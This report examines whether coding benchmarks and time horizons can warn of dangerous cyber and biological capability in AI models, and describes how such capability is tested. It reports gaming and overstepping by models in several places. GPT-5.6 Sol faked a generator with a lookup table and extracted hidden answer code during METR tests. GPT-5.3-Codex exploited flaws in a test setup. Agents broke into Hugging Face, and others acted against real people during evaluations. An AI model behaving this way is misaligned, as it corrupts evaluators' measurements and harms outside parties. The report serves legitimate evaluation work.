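Biologists do much of their work at a computer, analysing data, designing molecules and running specialised software. Coding ability helps directly with all of these tasks, and models can now build some of the software themselves.

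*ReproBAIT* (Muthupandiyan, Dur and colleagues, 2026) tested whether coding agents could rebuild three published AI tools for biology and chemistry. Each agent received either the abstract or the full text of the paper describing the tool, along with the training data and 12 hours on one graphics processor, but had no internet access. The researchers scored each rebuilt tool against the original on one measure.

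ProteinMPNN, one of the three, proposes a sequence of building blocks for a given protein shape. Given the full paper, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 built versions that averaged 109.5% of the original's score. When the researchers ran the original training code for the same 12 hours, it reached 89%. All four agents roughly matched a closed-source tool for designing molecules. No agent clearly reproduced the most complex tool, RFdiffusion3, which generates protein structures. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol appeared to succeed, but it had built a lookup table of known structures instead of a working generator. Attempts cost about $13 to $31 on average, depending on the tool.

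These results overstate what the agents can do in some respects. An agent can score above 100% on the chosen measure without building a better tool overall. The agents may also have remembered some of the answers. An automated check found signs of recall in 17 of 24 attempts at ProteinMPNN, which is old and widely copied, but in only three of 24 attempts at the closed-source tool. The closed-source result is therefore stronger evidence of skill, although its measure was easy and every agent scored near the maximum.

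Rebuilding a design tool would be of little use to a novice who can't keep cells alive, but it could be much more useful to an expert team trying to design something new. Coding ability is therefore more relevant to the thresholds for novel weapons than to those for known ones.

Laboratory robots also allow a coding agent to do some of the physical work. *ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on tasks that require both biology and programming, and every agent beat the median human expert. The experts had a doctorate or equivalent experience and at least two years of programming in Python, but they made both programming and biological mistakes. On a task that involved writing instructions for a liquid-handling robot, the experts averaged 20%, while two of the models scored 100% in all ten runs.

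Liu and colleagues then tried this in a real laboratory, where OpenAI's o4-mini-high wrote scripts for a robot to join pieces of harmless DNA. All three experiments worked. When a script failed to run, a human assistant showed the model the error message, and the model fixed the fault in one try. The procedure was standard and well documented, and the assistant told the model where the materials were. Even so, programming skill replaced some manual skill, and the link between coding and practical biology will probably strengthen as more laboratories use robots.

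### Biology at the bench

The evidence for a link is weak when no robot is involved. Hong and colleagues divided 153 participants, most of them undergraduates with little laboratory experience, into two groups. One group had the internet, and the other also had leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. In the group with models, 5.2% completed the core tasks, which together modelled the steps needed to produce a virus, compared with 6.6% of the group with only the internet.

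The models may have helped a little. People who used them got further through most of the procedures, and a pooled analysis estimated that access made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. Both groups rated YouTube the most helpful resource.

Models give novices much more help when the work is done entirely on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found that access to models raised novices' accuracy on written questions and coding tasks in biology from about 5% to over 17%. The two studies used different tasks, so the contrast is only suggestive, but it has a plausible explanation. A coding agent can run its program and detect an error within seconds, whereas someone growing cells may wait days for a result, and the model has only that person's descriptions and photographs to work from.

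Better coding could still remove some obstacles in laboratory work. In one task in the trial by Hong and colleagues, participants had to choose the right DNA fragments, and the models often gave them incorrect sequences. An agent that could run sequence-analysis software and check its own answer might have done better. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, found that agents could help cut the time needed to design plasmids (rings of DNA used in genetic engineering) from weeks to days. AISI credited this mainly to agentic skills such as retrieving information and using specialised software, although the models still struggled to complete a design from start to finish.

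AISI also reports that novices in its internal studies succeeded at hard laboratory tasks when they had access to a model, and that those who used it more were more likely to succeed. This is weaker evidence than a randomised trial, because AISI does not give success rates or say how a group without a model did, and the most motivated participants may have used the model most. But the randomised trial tested models from mid-2025, and current ones are much better at using software, so its result can't rule out a stronger link today.

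### What correlations between scores can show

Models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on others. Epoch AI compared commonly used benchmarks in pairs and found a median rank correlation of 0.73, where 1 would mean that the models ranked in the same order on both. The median was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 for those in different categories. The categories were maths, coding, reasoning and "other", so these figures do not directly measure how well coding scores predict cyber or biology scores.

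Some researchers attribute such patterns to a general ability that contributes to every score. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) found that one factor accounted for 90% of the variation among 19 models on five tests. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) reviews two earlier studies, in which the average correlation between tests was 0.56 and 0.73 respectively. The first study found several related abilities rather than a single general one, and the most important of them correlated strongly with model size (0.70).

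Much of this agreement may come from comparing old models with new ones. Imagine nine models, three from each of three generations. Each generation beats the previous one at both coding and biology, but within each generation the biology ranking is the reverse of the coding ranking. The rank correlation between coding and biology across all nine models is still 0.8. That figure would mislead an evaluator, who usually has to judge a new model against its contemporaries. Epoch AI warns that benchmarks covering a wide range of release dates tend to show higher correlations for this reason.

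The correlation between two particular tests can be very different from the average. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* reports a correlation of only 0.04 between a test of writing short programs and a test of hard general knowledge. The two skills might be nearly independent, or the low figure might come from a small sample, since the analysis accepted pairs of tests with as few as five models in common.

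Some signs suggest that coding ability is closer to cyber ability than to scientific ability. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* found a second, weaker pattern in scores beyond general capability, in which models are good at agentic tasks but poor at vision and maths. It is named after Anthropic's Claude models, which fit it well. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) later confirmed the gap between software engineering and maths, though it may be narrowing. *A fast and loose clustering of LLM benchmarks*, an informal analysis on the forum LessWrong, grouped a task about breaking into secret files with other agentic work and put doctoral-level science questions in a separate cluster. These results fit the idea that hacking and coding share skills, but the evidence is thin, and the second pattern in Epoch AI's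 data was only borderline significant.

Each of Epoch AI's capability indices gives every model a capability C and every benchmark a difficulty D, then predicts the model's score as 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D))), where a sets how sharply scores rise with capability. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the method, acknowledges that a single number cannot fully describe what a model can do. Epoch AI therefore also calculates separate indices for software engineering, maths and cyber. The general index contained almost no cyber tests, so Epoch AI had to add 34 for the cyber version.

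These separate indices cannot show whether coding and cyber improve at the same rate. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* explains that the method scales them all to rise at the same overall pace as the general index. The indices can still reveal a model that suddenly moves ahead in one field, as Mythos Preview did in cyber.

Given the shared trend, a model with record coding scores will probably be strong in other areas too. The trend doesn't show that better coding caused the other gains, because larger models and more training could have produced all of them. A developer could test the causal claim by giving one copy of a model extra training on ordinary programming, with no security or biology tasks, and comparing its cyber and biology scores with those of a copy without that training.

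### What a coding result justifies

A clear rise in coding ability justifies immediately running the cyber tests and the computer-based biological tests on the version of the model that showed the rise. A developer can set an alert threshold, a coding score that prompts closer study well before the model is likely to be dangerous. This threshold can be low because a false alarm takes up only some testing time.

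A rise in coding scores does not justify declaring that a model has crossed a cyber or biological threshold. Coding tests don't measure whether the model can break into a defended network or help a novice fix failing experiments, so they can't show whether it removes an attacker's bottleneck.

A flat coding score doesn't justify skipping the specific tests either, as GPT-5.3-Codex shows. A developer should also run the cyber tests whenever it has trained a model directly on security tasks or the model gets much better at operating a computer. It should repeat them on later versions of the same model, since Mythos Preview improved so much between versions. Tests of practical laboratory help need their own schedule. OpenAI's models reached High in biology before cyber, and a developer that waited for a jump in coding could start those tests too late.

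## Measuring how much software work a model can do alone

Anthropic and METR have both measured models' coding ability by the time a skilled person would need to do the same work. Benchmark percentages are a poor unit for a coding alert threshold, because scoring 70% on an easy test can take less skill than scoring 30% on a hard one.

### Anthropic's two-to-eight-hour checkpoint

From October 2024, versions 2.0 to 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy included a checkpoint for models that could do "a wide range of 2-8 hour software engineering tasks" on their own. Anthropic set this checkpoint below its two thresholds for automated AI research, the lower of which was the ability to do all the work of an entry-level, remote researcher at the company. If a model couldn't do the software tasks, it couldn't do the researcher's job either, so Anthropic could rule out both thresholds without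 harder tests.

By the time a model reached the checkpoint, Anthropic would aim to have met, or nearly met, its ASL-3 security standard, which protects a model's weights from thieves other than states. It would also share an update on its progress and start testing for the full research threshold and any additional risks, but the checkpoint did not stop a release. Anthropic also saw the checkpoint as a step towards other worrying abilities, such as a model copying itself without human help, but did not connect it to cyberattacks or weapons.

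The wording also didn't specify how often a model had to succeed. AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), an interview with a METR researcher, gives 4 hours 50 minutes as the task length at which Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 should succeed about half the time. That is well inside Anthropic's range. An evaluator who wanted success four times out of five would use METR's 80% estimate for the same model, which was about 27 minutes, far below the range.

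Anthropic has since stopped using hours of software work as the trigger. Its July 2026 threshold for automated research depends on whether AI has doubled the pace of AI progress, as Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Models had already exceeded the old range, since METR's estimate for Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, was about 12 hours.

### How METR measures a time horizon

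A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete with a given probability, usually 50%, where length is the time a skilled human needs to do the task. METR introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) and later expanded its task suite to 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Training a classifier takes a person about 45 minutes, and training an image model that resists deliberately misleading pictures takes about four hours, according to The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos*. emptysqua.re's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* describes one of the longer tasks, speeding up a Python program by using a graphics processor, which takes a specialist about eight hours.

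METR first measures how long each task takes people. It pays professionals with about five years' experience on average to do the task as fast as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the agent. It then takes the geometric mean of the successful times. For times of one hour and four hours, this is two hours, compared with an ordinary average of two and a half. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, these people have little or no background on the project. A two-hour task would therefore take a new employee or a freelancer two hours, but someone who already knew the code would finish sooner.

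Next, METR gives the agent six independent attempts at every task, with limits on time and tokens. Models sometimes pass a test without doing the work, so METR uses both software and staff to check for suspicious successes. Several people review these before METR settles the scores. The whole process usually takes at least one to two weeks per model.

METR then fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that runs from near-certain success on very short tasks to near-certain failure on very long ones:

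P = 1 / (1 + exp(−b(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

Here P is the predicted chance of success, t is the time a skilled person needs for the task, h is the 50% time horizon, and b sets how sharply that chance falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the exponent is zero and P is one half.

Suppose h is 4 hours and b is 0.7. Each doubling of the task's length then roughly halves the odds of success, because exp(−0.7) is about 0.5. The odds are even at 4 hours, about two to one at 2 hours and about four to one at 1 hour. Four-to-one odds are an 80% probability, so this model's 80% horizon is about 1 hour.

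| Time a skilled person needs | Predicted chance that the model succeeds |
|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 94% |
| 30 minutes | 89% |
| 1 hour | 80% |
| 2 hours | 67% |
| 4 hours | 50% |
| 8 hours | 33% |
| 16 hours | 20% |

On the same curve, the 99% horizon is only about two and a half minutes. METR doesn't report 99% horizons because doing so would take many more very short tasks, and a few broken ones could distort the result. Which reliability level matters depends on the threat. An attacker who can easily retry may care most about the 50% horizon, while one who would be exposed by a single mistake needs a much more reliable model.

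The time horizon measures how difficult a task an agent can complete, based on how long the task takes people, not how long the agent can work unattended. An agent that succeeds is typically several times faster than a person. A model's chance of success also varies between tasks of the same length, so a 50% horizon doesn't mean a 50% chance on each one. GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The earlier calculation, in which a 2% chance of success became 87% over 100 attempts, assumed that attempts were independent. If a model fails some tasks every time, retrying will help an attacker less than the calculation suggests.

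### The estimates so far

*AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026) lists METR's estimates of the 50% horizon, which run from 2 seconds for GPT-2, a 2019 model, to about 2 hours for OpenAI's o3 and about 12 hours for Opus 4.6. The Opus 4.6 estimate is very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours (Cotra, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, 2026). In May 2026 METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, the first model to measure above 16 hours. METR considers its measurements above 16 hours unreliable and doesn't give precise estimates there.

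In its original paper, METR found that time horizons were doubling about every seven months. More recent models have improved faster, and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, puts the doubling time at four months. Over a year, the horizon would grow by a factor of about 3.3 at the slower rate and 8 at the faster one. Anthropic's range of two to eight hours spans two doublings, so a model series would cross it in 14 months at the slower rate and eight months at the faster one.

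The trend has surprised people who follow it closely. In January 2026 Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted that the longest horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. By early March Cotra thought the software forecasts were much too conservative.

METR published a further update in November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). It added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones that a program can't easily mark. Newsroom America reports that some abilities are still improving exponentially, but models are weaker on tasks that require judgement than on coding.

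### Why better models are harder to measure

The doubling time is more robust than the horizons themselves. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a reanalysis on the forum LessWrong, ErnestScribbler (2026) tried several ways of handling uncertainty in the human times. Each changed the doubling time by less than 10%, which is under two weeks for a four-month doubling time. But a systematic error in the human times as large as the typical difference between people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3.

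This is a problem for using the horizon as a threshold, because whether a model has crossed a threshold depends on the level of its horizon. With an error of a factor of 2.3, an estimate of 8 hours could mean a true horizon anywhere from about 3.5 to 18 hours. If the horizon doubles every four months, the same error could lead an evaluator to date a crossing almost five months too early or too late.

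METR's estimates have a known bias that makes models look weaker than they are. METR averages only successful human attempts, which leaves out people who gave up and makes hard tasks look shorter than they really are. When ErnestScribbler accounted for failed attempts, time horizons rose by 28–47%.

The newest models are hard to measure mainly because there are too few long tasks. Only five of the 228 tasks take people 16 hours or more. Six attempts at each would give 30 results, but those results would be far from independent, and one faulty task would affect a fifth of them. The human times are also less reliable for long tasks. The suite introduced in METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) has 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but METR has measured human times for only five of them and relies on estimates for the rest.

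When a model solves nearly every task, the results show that its horizon is long but not at what task length its success rate starts to fall, so the interval for Opus 4.6 extends much further up than down. The lower end is more useful for an alert threshold. An evaluator could be fairly confident that Opus 4.6's horizon was above five hours without knowing whether it was nearer 12 or 60.

Statistical choices also matter more in this range. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) describes a mistake in the original fitting procedure. Correcting it lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20% and changed those of earlier models less.

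The curve also assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for a model by the same amount. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested this with results from 26 models and found that it fails for tasks that take people between about 2 and 30 minutes. Within that range, longer tasks are hardly any harder for models, while outside it difficulty rises roughly as METR assumes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 minutes is therefore much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Anthropic's range was in the part of the scale where difficulty does rise with human time, so this criticism affects the early history of the trend more than the old checkpoint.

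Some models also cheat. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before release and detected cheating more often than in any public model it had tested with the same basic setup. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. The measured horizon depended heavily on how METR detected and treated these attempts. Counting them as failures can understate the model's ability, since it might have been able to do the tasks honestly, but counting them as successes can overstate it.

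### SWE-bench and private coding tests

SWE-bench was the standard test of coding agents for years. Each problem comes from a real bug report or feature request in an open-source Python project. Hidden tests check the agent's code changes, as in OpenAI's internal coding test.

The projects and their human solutions are public, so a model may have read the solutions in training. In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, the most widely used version, because models had seen some of the solutions and many of the remaining problems had faulty tests. It recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead. When OpenAI launched Astra in September, the coding test at the top of its *GPT-6 Astra* was Terminal-Bench 4.0, in which agents work on a command line.

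Evaluators can compare models over several years by combining many tests into one index, as Epoch AI does for software engineering. GPT-6 Astra, the first model that OpenAI rated Critical in cyber, did not have the highest score on this index. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that Astra scored 164 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 167, although Astra scored higher on Epoch AI's general index.

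Developers can avoid leaked answers by writing tests from their own private code. OpenAI did this with Monorepo-Bench but dropped the test because scores were approaching the maximum. That may partly explain why GPT-5.3-Codex scored about the same as its predecessor on it. OpenAI also dropped a set of questions based on obstacles in its own research, after a review found that some could not be solved under the test conditions.

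### OpenAI's debugging test

OpenAI now measures coding ability mainly as part of its threshold for AI self-improvement. A model rates High if, roughly, it helps each researcher as much as a very good mid-career research engineer would. One test uses 41 real bugs from OpenAI's research experiments, each of which took experienced researchers hours to days to fix. The model has to search through a lot of code and data to find the cause, but doesn't have to build anything very new. OpenAI expects models to get better at debugging before they get better at research in general, which would make debugging a good early signal.

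Astra scored 78.05%, or 32 of the 41 bugs, which is better than GPT-5.6 Sol but below OpenAI's indicative threshold for High. With so few bugs, each one changes the score by 2.4 percentage points, and a 95% interval around Astra's score runs from about 63% to 88%. A model could cross an indicative threshold within that range by luck, so OpenAI runs several other tests alongside this one.

| Test | What the model has to do | Conditions |
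|---|---|---|
| KernelGen 1P | Write and speed up low-level code for OpenAI's own hardware | The code must be correct and faster than a baseline |
| NanoGPT | Make a small language model train faster | One graphics processor; the best human solution cuts training time by 72% |
| PostTrainBench Lite | Improve an existing open model by training it further | One graphics processor and five hours |
| MLE-Bench Revised | Enter 72 machine-learning competitions | Up to three scored submissions for each |

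These tasks are much closer to AI research than SWE-bench is, but they are small. OpenAI points out that success on NanoGPT does not show that a model can design and carry out a frontier training run.

Astra reached OpenAI's highest cyber threshold while its debugging score was still below the mark for High in self-improvement, which also complicates using coding ability as a warning of cyber risk.

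### Would anyone use the code?

A program marks most of these tests, and critics object that passing them is not the same as doing useful work. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* argues, among other criticisms of the time horizon, that its tasks are unrealistic. An automatic marker usually checks only whether the code works, but the maintainers of a real software project also want code that is readable, follows the project's conventions and comes with its own tests.

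Good evidence supports this objection. In a 2025 comparison using 18 tasks from two large open-source projects, METR reports that agents performed substantially worse when people judged their work as a whole than when it was scored automatically. The agents often wrote code that worked but was hard to use as it stood because of missing tests, poor formatting or general quality. In a later METR study, maintainers reviewed solutions that had passed SWE-bench and rejected half of them, mainly for code quality and breaches of convention, according to *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows*.

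Losing half of the passing solutions has a large effect on a time horizon. The model in the worked example passes 80% of one-hour tasks and 50% of four-hour tasks. If maintainers accept half of its passing solutions at every task length, it produces usable code on 40% of one-hour tasks and 25% of four-hour tasks. Its rate of usable code could never exceed 50%, even on the shortest tasks, so it would have no 50% time horizon for usable work.

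Maintainers also reject human work, so an agent's acceptance rate should be compared with the rate for a competent person's first attempt. Human contributors normally get comments and a chance to revise, and an agent given the same chance could probably fix many complaints about formatting or missing tests. The studies used models that are now old. They are strong evidence that passing scores overstate how much work models finish, but much weaker evidence that models cannot finish it.

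### Performance on real work

AI companies have begun to measure agents on the work their staff give them. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports results from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). Agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help and succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs, but they failed 75% of complex coding tasks in inference, the running of trained models.

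*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) uses OpenAI's data and similar data from Google to argue that benchmark horizons are badly misleading. Naam estimates that the best models of September 2026 would have an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours on METR's scale. That would be 133 times OpenAI's figure for its internal work (about 12 minutes) and 177 times Google's (about 9 minutes).

Part of that gap comes from the comparison itself. Naam inferred the 26.7 hours from Epoch AI's general capability index, not from a METR measurement, and the figure is in the range where METR considers even direct measurements unreliable. When Naam matched the estimates to the models that the companies had tested, the gaps were smaller but still very large, at 33 and 41 times.

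Some real tasks may also be impossible, such as a requested change that depends on a missing file. Suppose this were true of 15% of requests in the worked example. To succeed on 80% of all requests, the model would have to succeed on about 94% of the possible ones, so its 80% horizon would fall from an hour to about 15 minutes without any change in its ability. This could help explain why OpenAI's agents complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour tasks but have an 80% horizon of only 12 minutes, if the two figures describe similar work. Naam discusses impossible tasks as an objection but doesn't think it rescues the forecasts.

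Newer models have not closed the gap. Kelly Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that Epoch AI gave six models real tasks from its own work. None met the standard that Epoch AI expects of an employee, not even the two models in the title, which lead its general index. In November, METR tested whether models could design new AI evaluations, and its staff did not consider any of the results useful. However, Newsroom America reports that newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 are now "borderline above the bar" on these tasks, whereas models a year earlier were clearly below it.

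The gap between passing tests and producing usable work matters most for predicting whether AI can replace researchers or programmers. It gives less reassurance about cyberattacks, because an exploit that works doesn't also have to be tidy, easy to maintain or consistent with a project's conventions. A computer can also often check whether an attack on a test system has succeeded, and models have improved fastest on work that can be checked automatically. A long intrusion into an unfamiliar network is more like ordinary office work, with missing information and no clear signal of success, so time horizons measured on benchmarks probably overstate what models can do there.

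## Testing for dangerous cyber capability

Coding scores don't show whether a model can break into computer systems, so evaluators also test that directly. The simplest tests are security puzzles. Others use known flaws in real software or simulate a company's network. In the most realistic tests, experts watch a model attack well-protected software in a laboratory. More realistic tests cost more and give fewer results. Before releasing Astra, OpenAI ran one test with 869 known flaws but describes only two trials against well-protected products.

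### Capture-the-flag puzzles

A capture-the-flag puzzle is a small system with a deliberate weakness that the solver must exploit to retrieve a hidden piece of text, called the flag. Scoring is simple because the model either returns the flag or doesn't. Plenty of puzzles are also available from human competitions.

OpenAI sorted its puzzles into high-school, college and professional levels, and by February 2026 it reported only the professional ones, which require at least two linked steps and so can't be solved by copying a textbook example. AISI uses a similar four-level scale, from novice to expert. Apprentice-level tasks need less than a year's experience, while expert-level tasks typically need ten years or more. Models reached the apprentice level in 2023 and began to complete expert-level tasks in 2025. By April 2026, Mythos Preview succeeded at expert-level tasks 73% of the time,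 according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*.

The puzzles leave out much of what makes a real attack hard. A solver knows that a weakness exists, whereas an attacker can spend weeks on a system without finding a usable one. Ghanem (2025), in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, also criticises the puzzles for their limited complexity and poor representation of defenders' monitoring. OpenAI points out that they follow a scripted path and test technical skills in isolation, so they can't show whether a model could run a whole operation. A high score is therefore weak evidence of danger. Low scores were more informative while models still got them, because a model that fails at isolated puzzles is unlikely to manage a long attack made up of similar problems.

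### Cyber time horizons

AISI uses its own puzzle-like tasks to estimate cyber time horizons. It timed human experts on more than a third of the tasks and relied on experts' estimates for the rest. With a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task, Anthropic's 2025 model Claude Sonnet 4.5 had an 80% horizon of 16 minutes.

These tasks are too easy for newer models. Only six of them take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12 hours. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt. GPT-5.5 solved five of them on every attempt, and the sixth on every attempt once AISI removed the token limit. Without the limit, models succeeded too often for AISI to calculate a time horizon. The limit allows AISI to compare models, but it understates every model's ability.

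In AISI's *More compute, more capability*, raising the token limit from 2.5 million to 50 million increased the time horizon of the best models from roughly 2 hours to 14. The 14-hour figure is probably an extrapolation, because it is longer than the longest task AISI had reported a few months earlier. About 8% of the tasks were solvable only with at least 10 million tokens, so a test with a lower limit would have recorded them all as failures.

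Progress also looked faster with the larger budget, with a trend about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens among models released over the previous year. If a horizon doubled every four months under the smaller limit, it would double every two and a half months under the larger one. AISI explains that older models gained little from extra tokens because they lost track of their work and couldn't recover from failures. An attacker can choose how much to spend, so results from the larger budget are a better guide to what a model could do if misused.

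### Known flaws in real software

Evaluators can make a test more realistic by using known flaws in real programs. They set up a vulnerable version of a program on an isolated machine and check whether the model can exploit the flaw.

CVE-Bench is a public test that uses flaws in web applications. OpenAI ran 34 of its 40 challenges, giving the model a general goal but not a description of the flaw or the application's source code. The score was the model's average single-attempt success rate over three runs. OpenAI's security experts consider these flaws fairly straightforward, so the company used the test mainly to measure consistency. The test provides little evidence about a model's ability to exploit flaws in operating systems, which OpenAI considers more relevant to serious attacks.

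ExploitGym, the test with 869 known flaws, covers a wider range of software, including the core of the Linux operating system. It gives the model much more help, including a description of the flaw and an input that triggers it. The model then has to turn this into a working attack on a test machine, with no credit for partial progress. A second AI agent checks that the attack used the intended flaw. Since the model is given the flaw, a high score shows skill at exploiting flaws but not at finding them. Published flaws can also appear in training data, which may have inflated Astra's perfect score on a related test, ExploitBench.

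Cyber tests can cause harm. According to OpenAI, its agents were working on ExploitGym when they broke into Hugging Face in July. OpenAI now uses a version of ExploitGym that stays offline throughout each run. AISI also had an incident in which agents took sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations during what it describes as a routine cyber evaluation. Evaluators have good reason to cut agents off from the internet, but offline tests can understate what a model could do with the online resources a real attacker would have.

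### Simulated networks

On a cyber range, the model gets a broad goal and has to plan its own route through the simulated network, combine several weaknesses and recover when something fails.

AISI's best-known range, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a company that AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. A second range, Cooling Tower, simulates an attack on an industrial control system. In April 2026 Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, succeeding in three of ten attempts. AISI later tested a newer version, which completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three of ten. GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in three of ten attempts. The Decoder reported that by the summer GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Mythos 5 could nearly complete the whole simulation.

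AISI also reports the average number of steps completed, which was 22 for the first version of Mythos Preview and 16 for Claude Opus 4.6. This average shows progress before any model finishes the range, but it can hide whether a model ever finishes. A model that always stops at step 22 has the same average as one that completes all 32 steps half the time and stops at step 12 otherwise, although only the second model ever takes over the network.

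Failures are also hard to interpret. The first version of Mythos Preview failed Cooling Tower, but it got stuck in the ordinary office computers, so AISI learned little about its ability to attack industrial equipment. A model can also fail because its token budget is too small. *More compute, more capability* reports that no model completed The Last Ones with fewer than 30 million tokens. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, an AISI study of seven models, found that performance rose steadily each time the token budget was multiplied, with no sign of levelling off.

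OpenAI's range has shorter scenarios. OpenAI acknowledges that they contain less clutter than a real network, which makes the best route easier to find. They also lack the defences and monitoring of a well-protected target. AISI's early ranges had the same weakness, and they started after the attacker had gained access to the network.

Most ranges contain a route that the designers planted, but a capable model may find another. In two of OpenAI's scenarios, GPT-5.3-Codex exploited a mistake in the test setup. After OpenAI fixed it, the model solved one scenario as intended and failed the other. Unplanned successes don't measure the intended skill, so a strict marker would reject them. But finding a route that the designers missed is also a worrying ability, and a real attacker would use any route that worked.

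### What counts as a pass

The same model can pass or fail a test depending on how many attempts it gets. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^n. A model with a 5% chance per attempt has a 1 − 0.95^16, or about 56%, chance of succeeding at least once in 16 attempts.

OpenAI uses this lenient rule for its cyber range, where a model passes a scenario if it succeeds at least once in 16 attempts. For its professional puzzles, OpenAI reports success within 12 attempts. CVE-Bench is stricter because it scores a model by its average success rate on a single attempt. The table shows how much the choice of rule changes the scores.

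| Chance of success per attempt | Expected score, single attempt | At least one success in 4 | At least one success in 12 | At least one success in 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 4% | 11% | 15% |
| 5% | 5% | 19% | 46% | 56% |
| 10% | 10% | 34% | 72% | 81% |
| 20% | 20% | 59% | 93% | 97% |
| 50% | 50% | 94% | over 99% | over 99% |

If a model had a 5% chance of completing any given scenario in OpenAI's range on each attempt, its expected score would be 56%, slightly above GPT-5.2-Codex's actual score of 53.33%. With a 10% chance, its expected score would be 81%, close to GPT-5.3-Codex's 80%. The real models' chances must have varied between scenarios, and some may have been close to zero or one. Still, a model could score 80% on the range while failing most individual attempts.

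Results under the lenient rule also depend heavily on luck. A model with a 5% chance per attempt will pass a scenario on some runs of the test and fail it on others, without any change in ability. Luck might explain why GPT-5.1-Codex-Max passed two scenarios that the newer GPT-5.2-Codex failed. Even 16 failures don't rule out a dangerous ability, since a model that succeeds one time in six would still fail all 16 attempts about 5% of the time.

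The right way to score repeated attempts depends on the attacker's situation. Someone looking for flaws in a copy of a program on their own computer can retry as often as their budget allows, so it is sensible to measure whether the model succeeds at least once in many attempts. The single-attempt success rate matters more for an attacker inside a monitored network, who may get only one chance.

Retries are becoming cheap. AISI estimates, as reported by The Decoder, that a 100-million-token attempt on AISI's range costs about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. Sixteen attempts would cost about $1,360 with Opus and $19 with DeepSeek. GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro are open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. AISI found that they performed about as well in cyber tests as closed models released four to seven months earlier.

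### GPT-5.3-Codex and the High threshold

In February 2026, OpenAI used three of these tests to judge whether GPT-5.3-Codex had reached High. OpenAI had studied past attacks that caused severe harm and concluded that each had required three skills, and it matched one test to each skill.

| Skill | Test | How OpenAI scores it | GPT-5.2-Codex | GPT-5.3-Codex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding and exploiting advanced flaws | Professional capture-the-flag puzzles | Success within 12 attempts | About the same as GPT-5.3-Codex | About the same as GPT-5.2-Codex |
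| Operating consistently | CVE-Bench | Average success on one attempt | 87% | 90% |
| Automating a whole attack | OpenAI's cyber range | At least one success in 16 attempts | 53.33% | 80% |

OpenAI called strong results on all three tests "necessary but not sufficient" for High, so a poor result on any one could rule out High, but passing all three couldn't confirm it. OpenAI therefore treated GPT-5.3-Codex, which passed all three, as High only as a precaution.

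The claim that all three are necessary is questionable. A model could be poor at attacking web applications but excellent at finding flaws in operating systems. It would do badly on CVE-Bench, so OpenAI would rule out High, even though the model might be more dangerous than one that passed. The rule works only if the three skills improve together, or if the thresholds are low enough that any dangerous model would pass.

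GPT-5.2-Codex and GPT-5.3-Codex also differed little in consistency. Their CVE-Bench scores were only three percentage points apart, or about one of the 34 challenges. OpenAI had decided that GPT-5.2-Codex wasn't consistent enough for High, and if that decision rested mainly on CVE-Bench, it was a very close call. The cyber range results are much better evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex was stronger, especially since it solved a difficult scenario that earlier models had solved only when OpenAI gave them key information.

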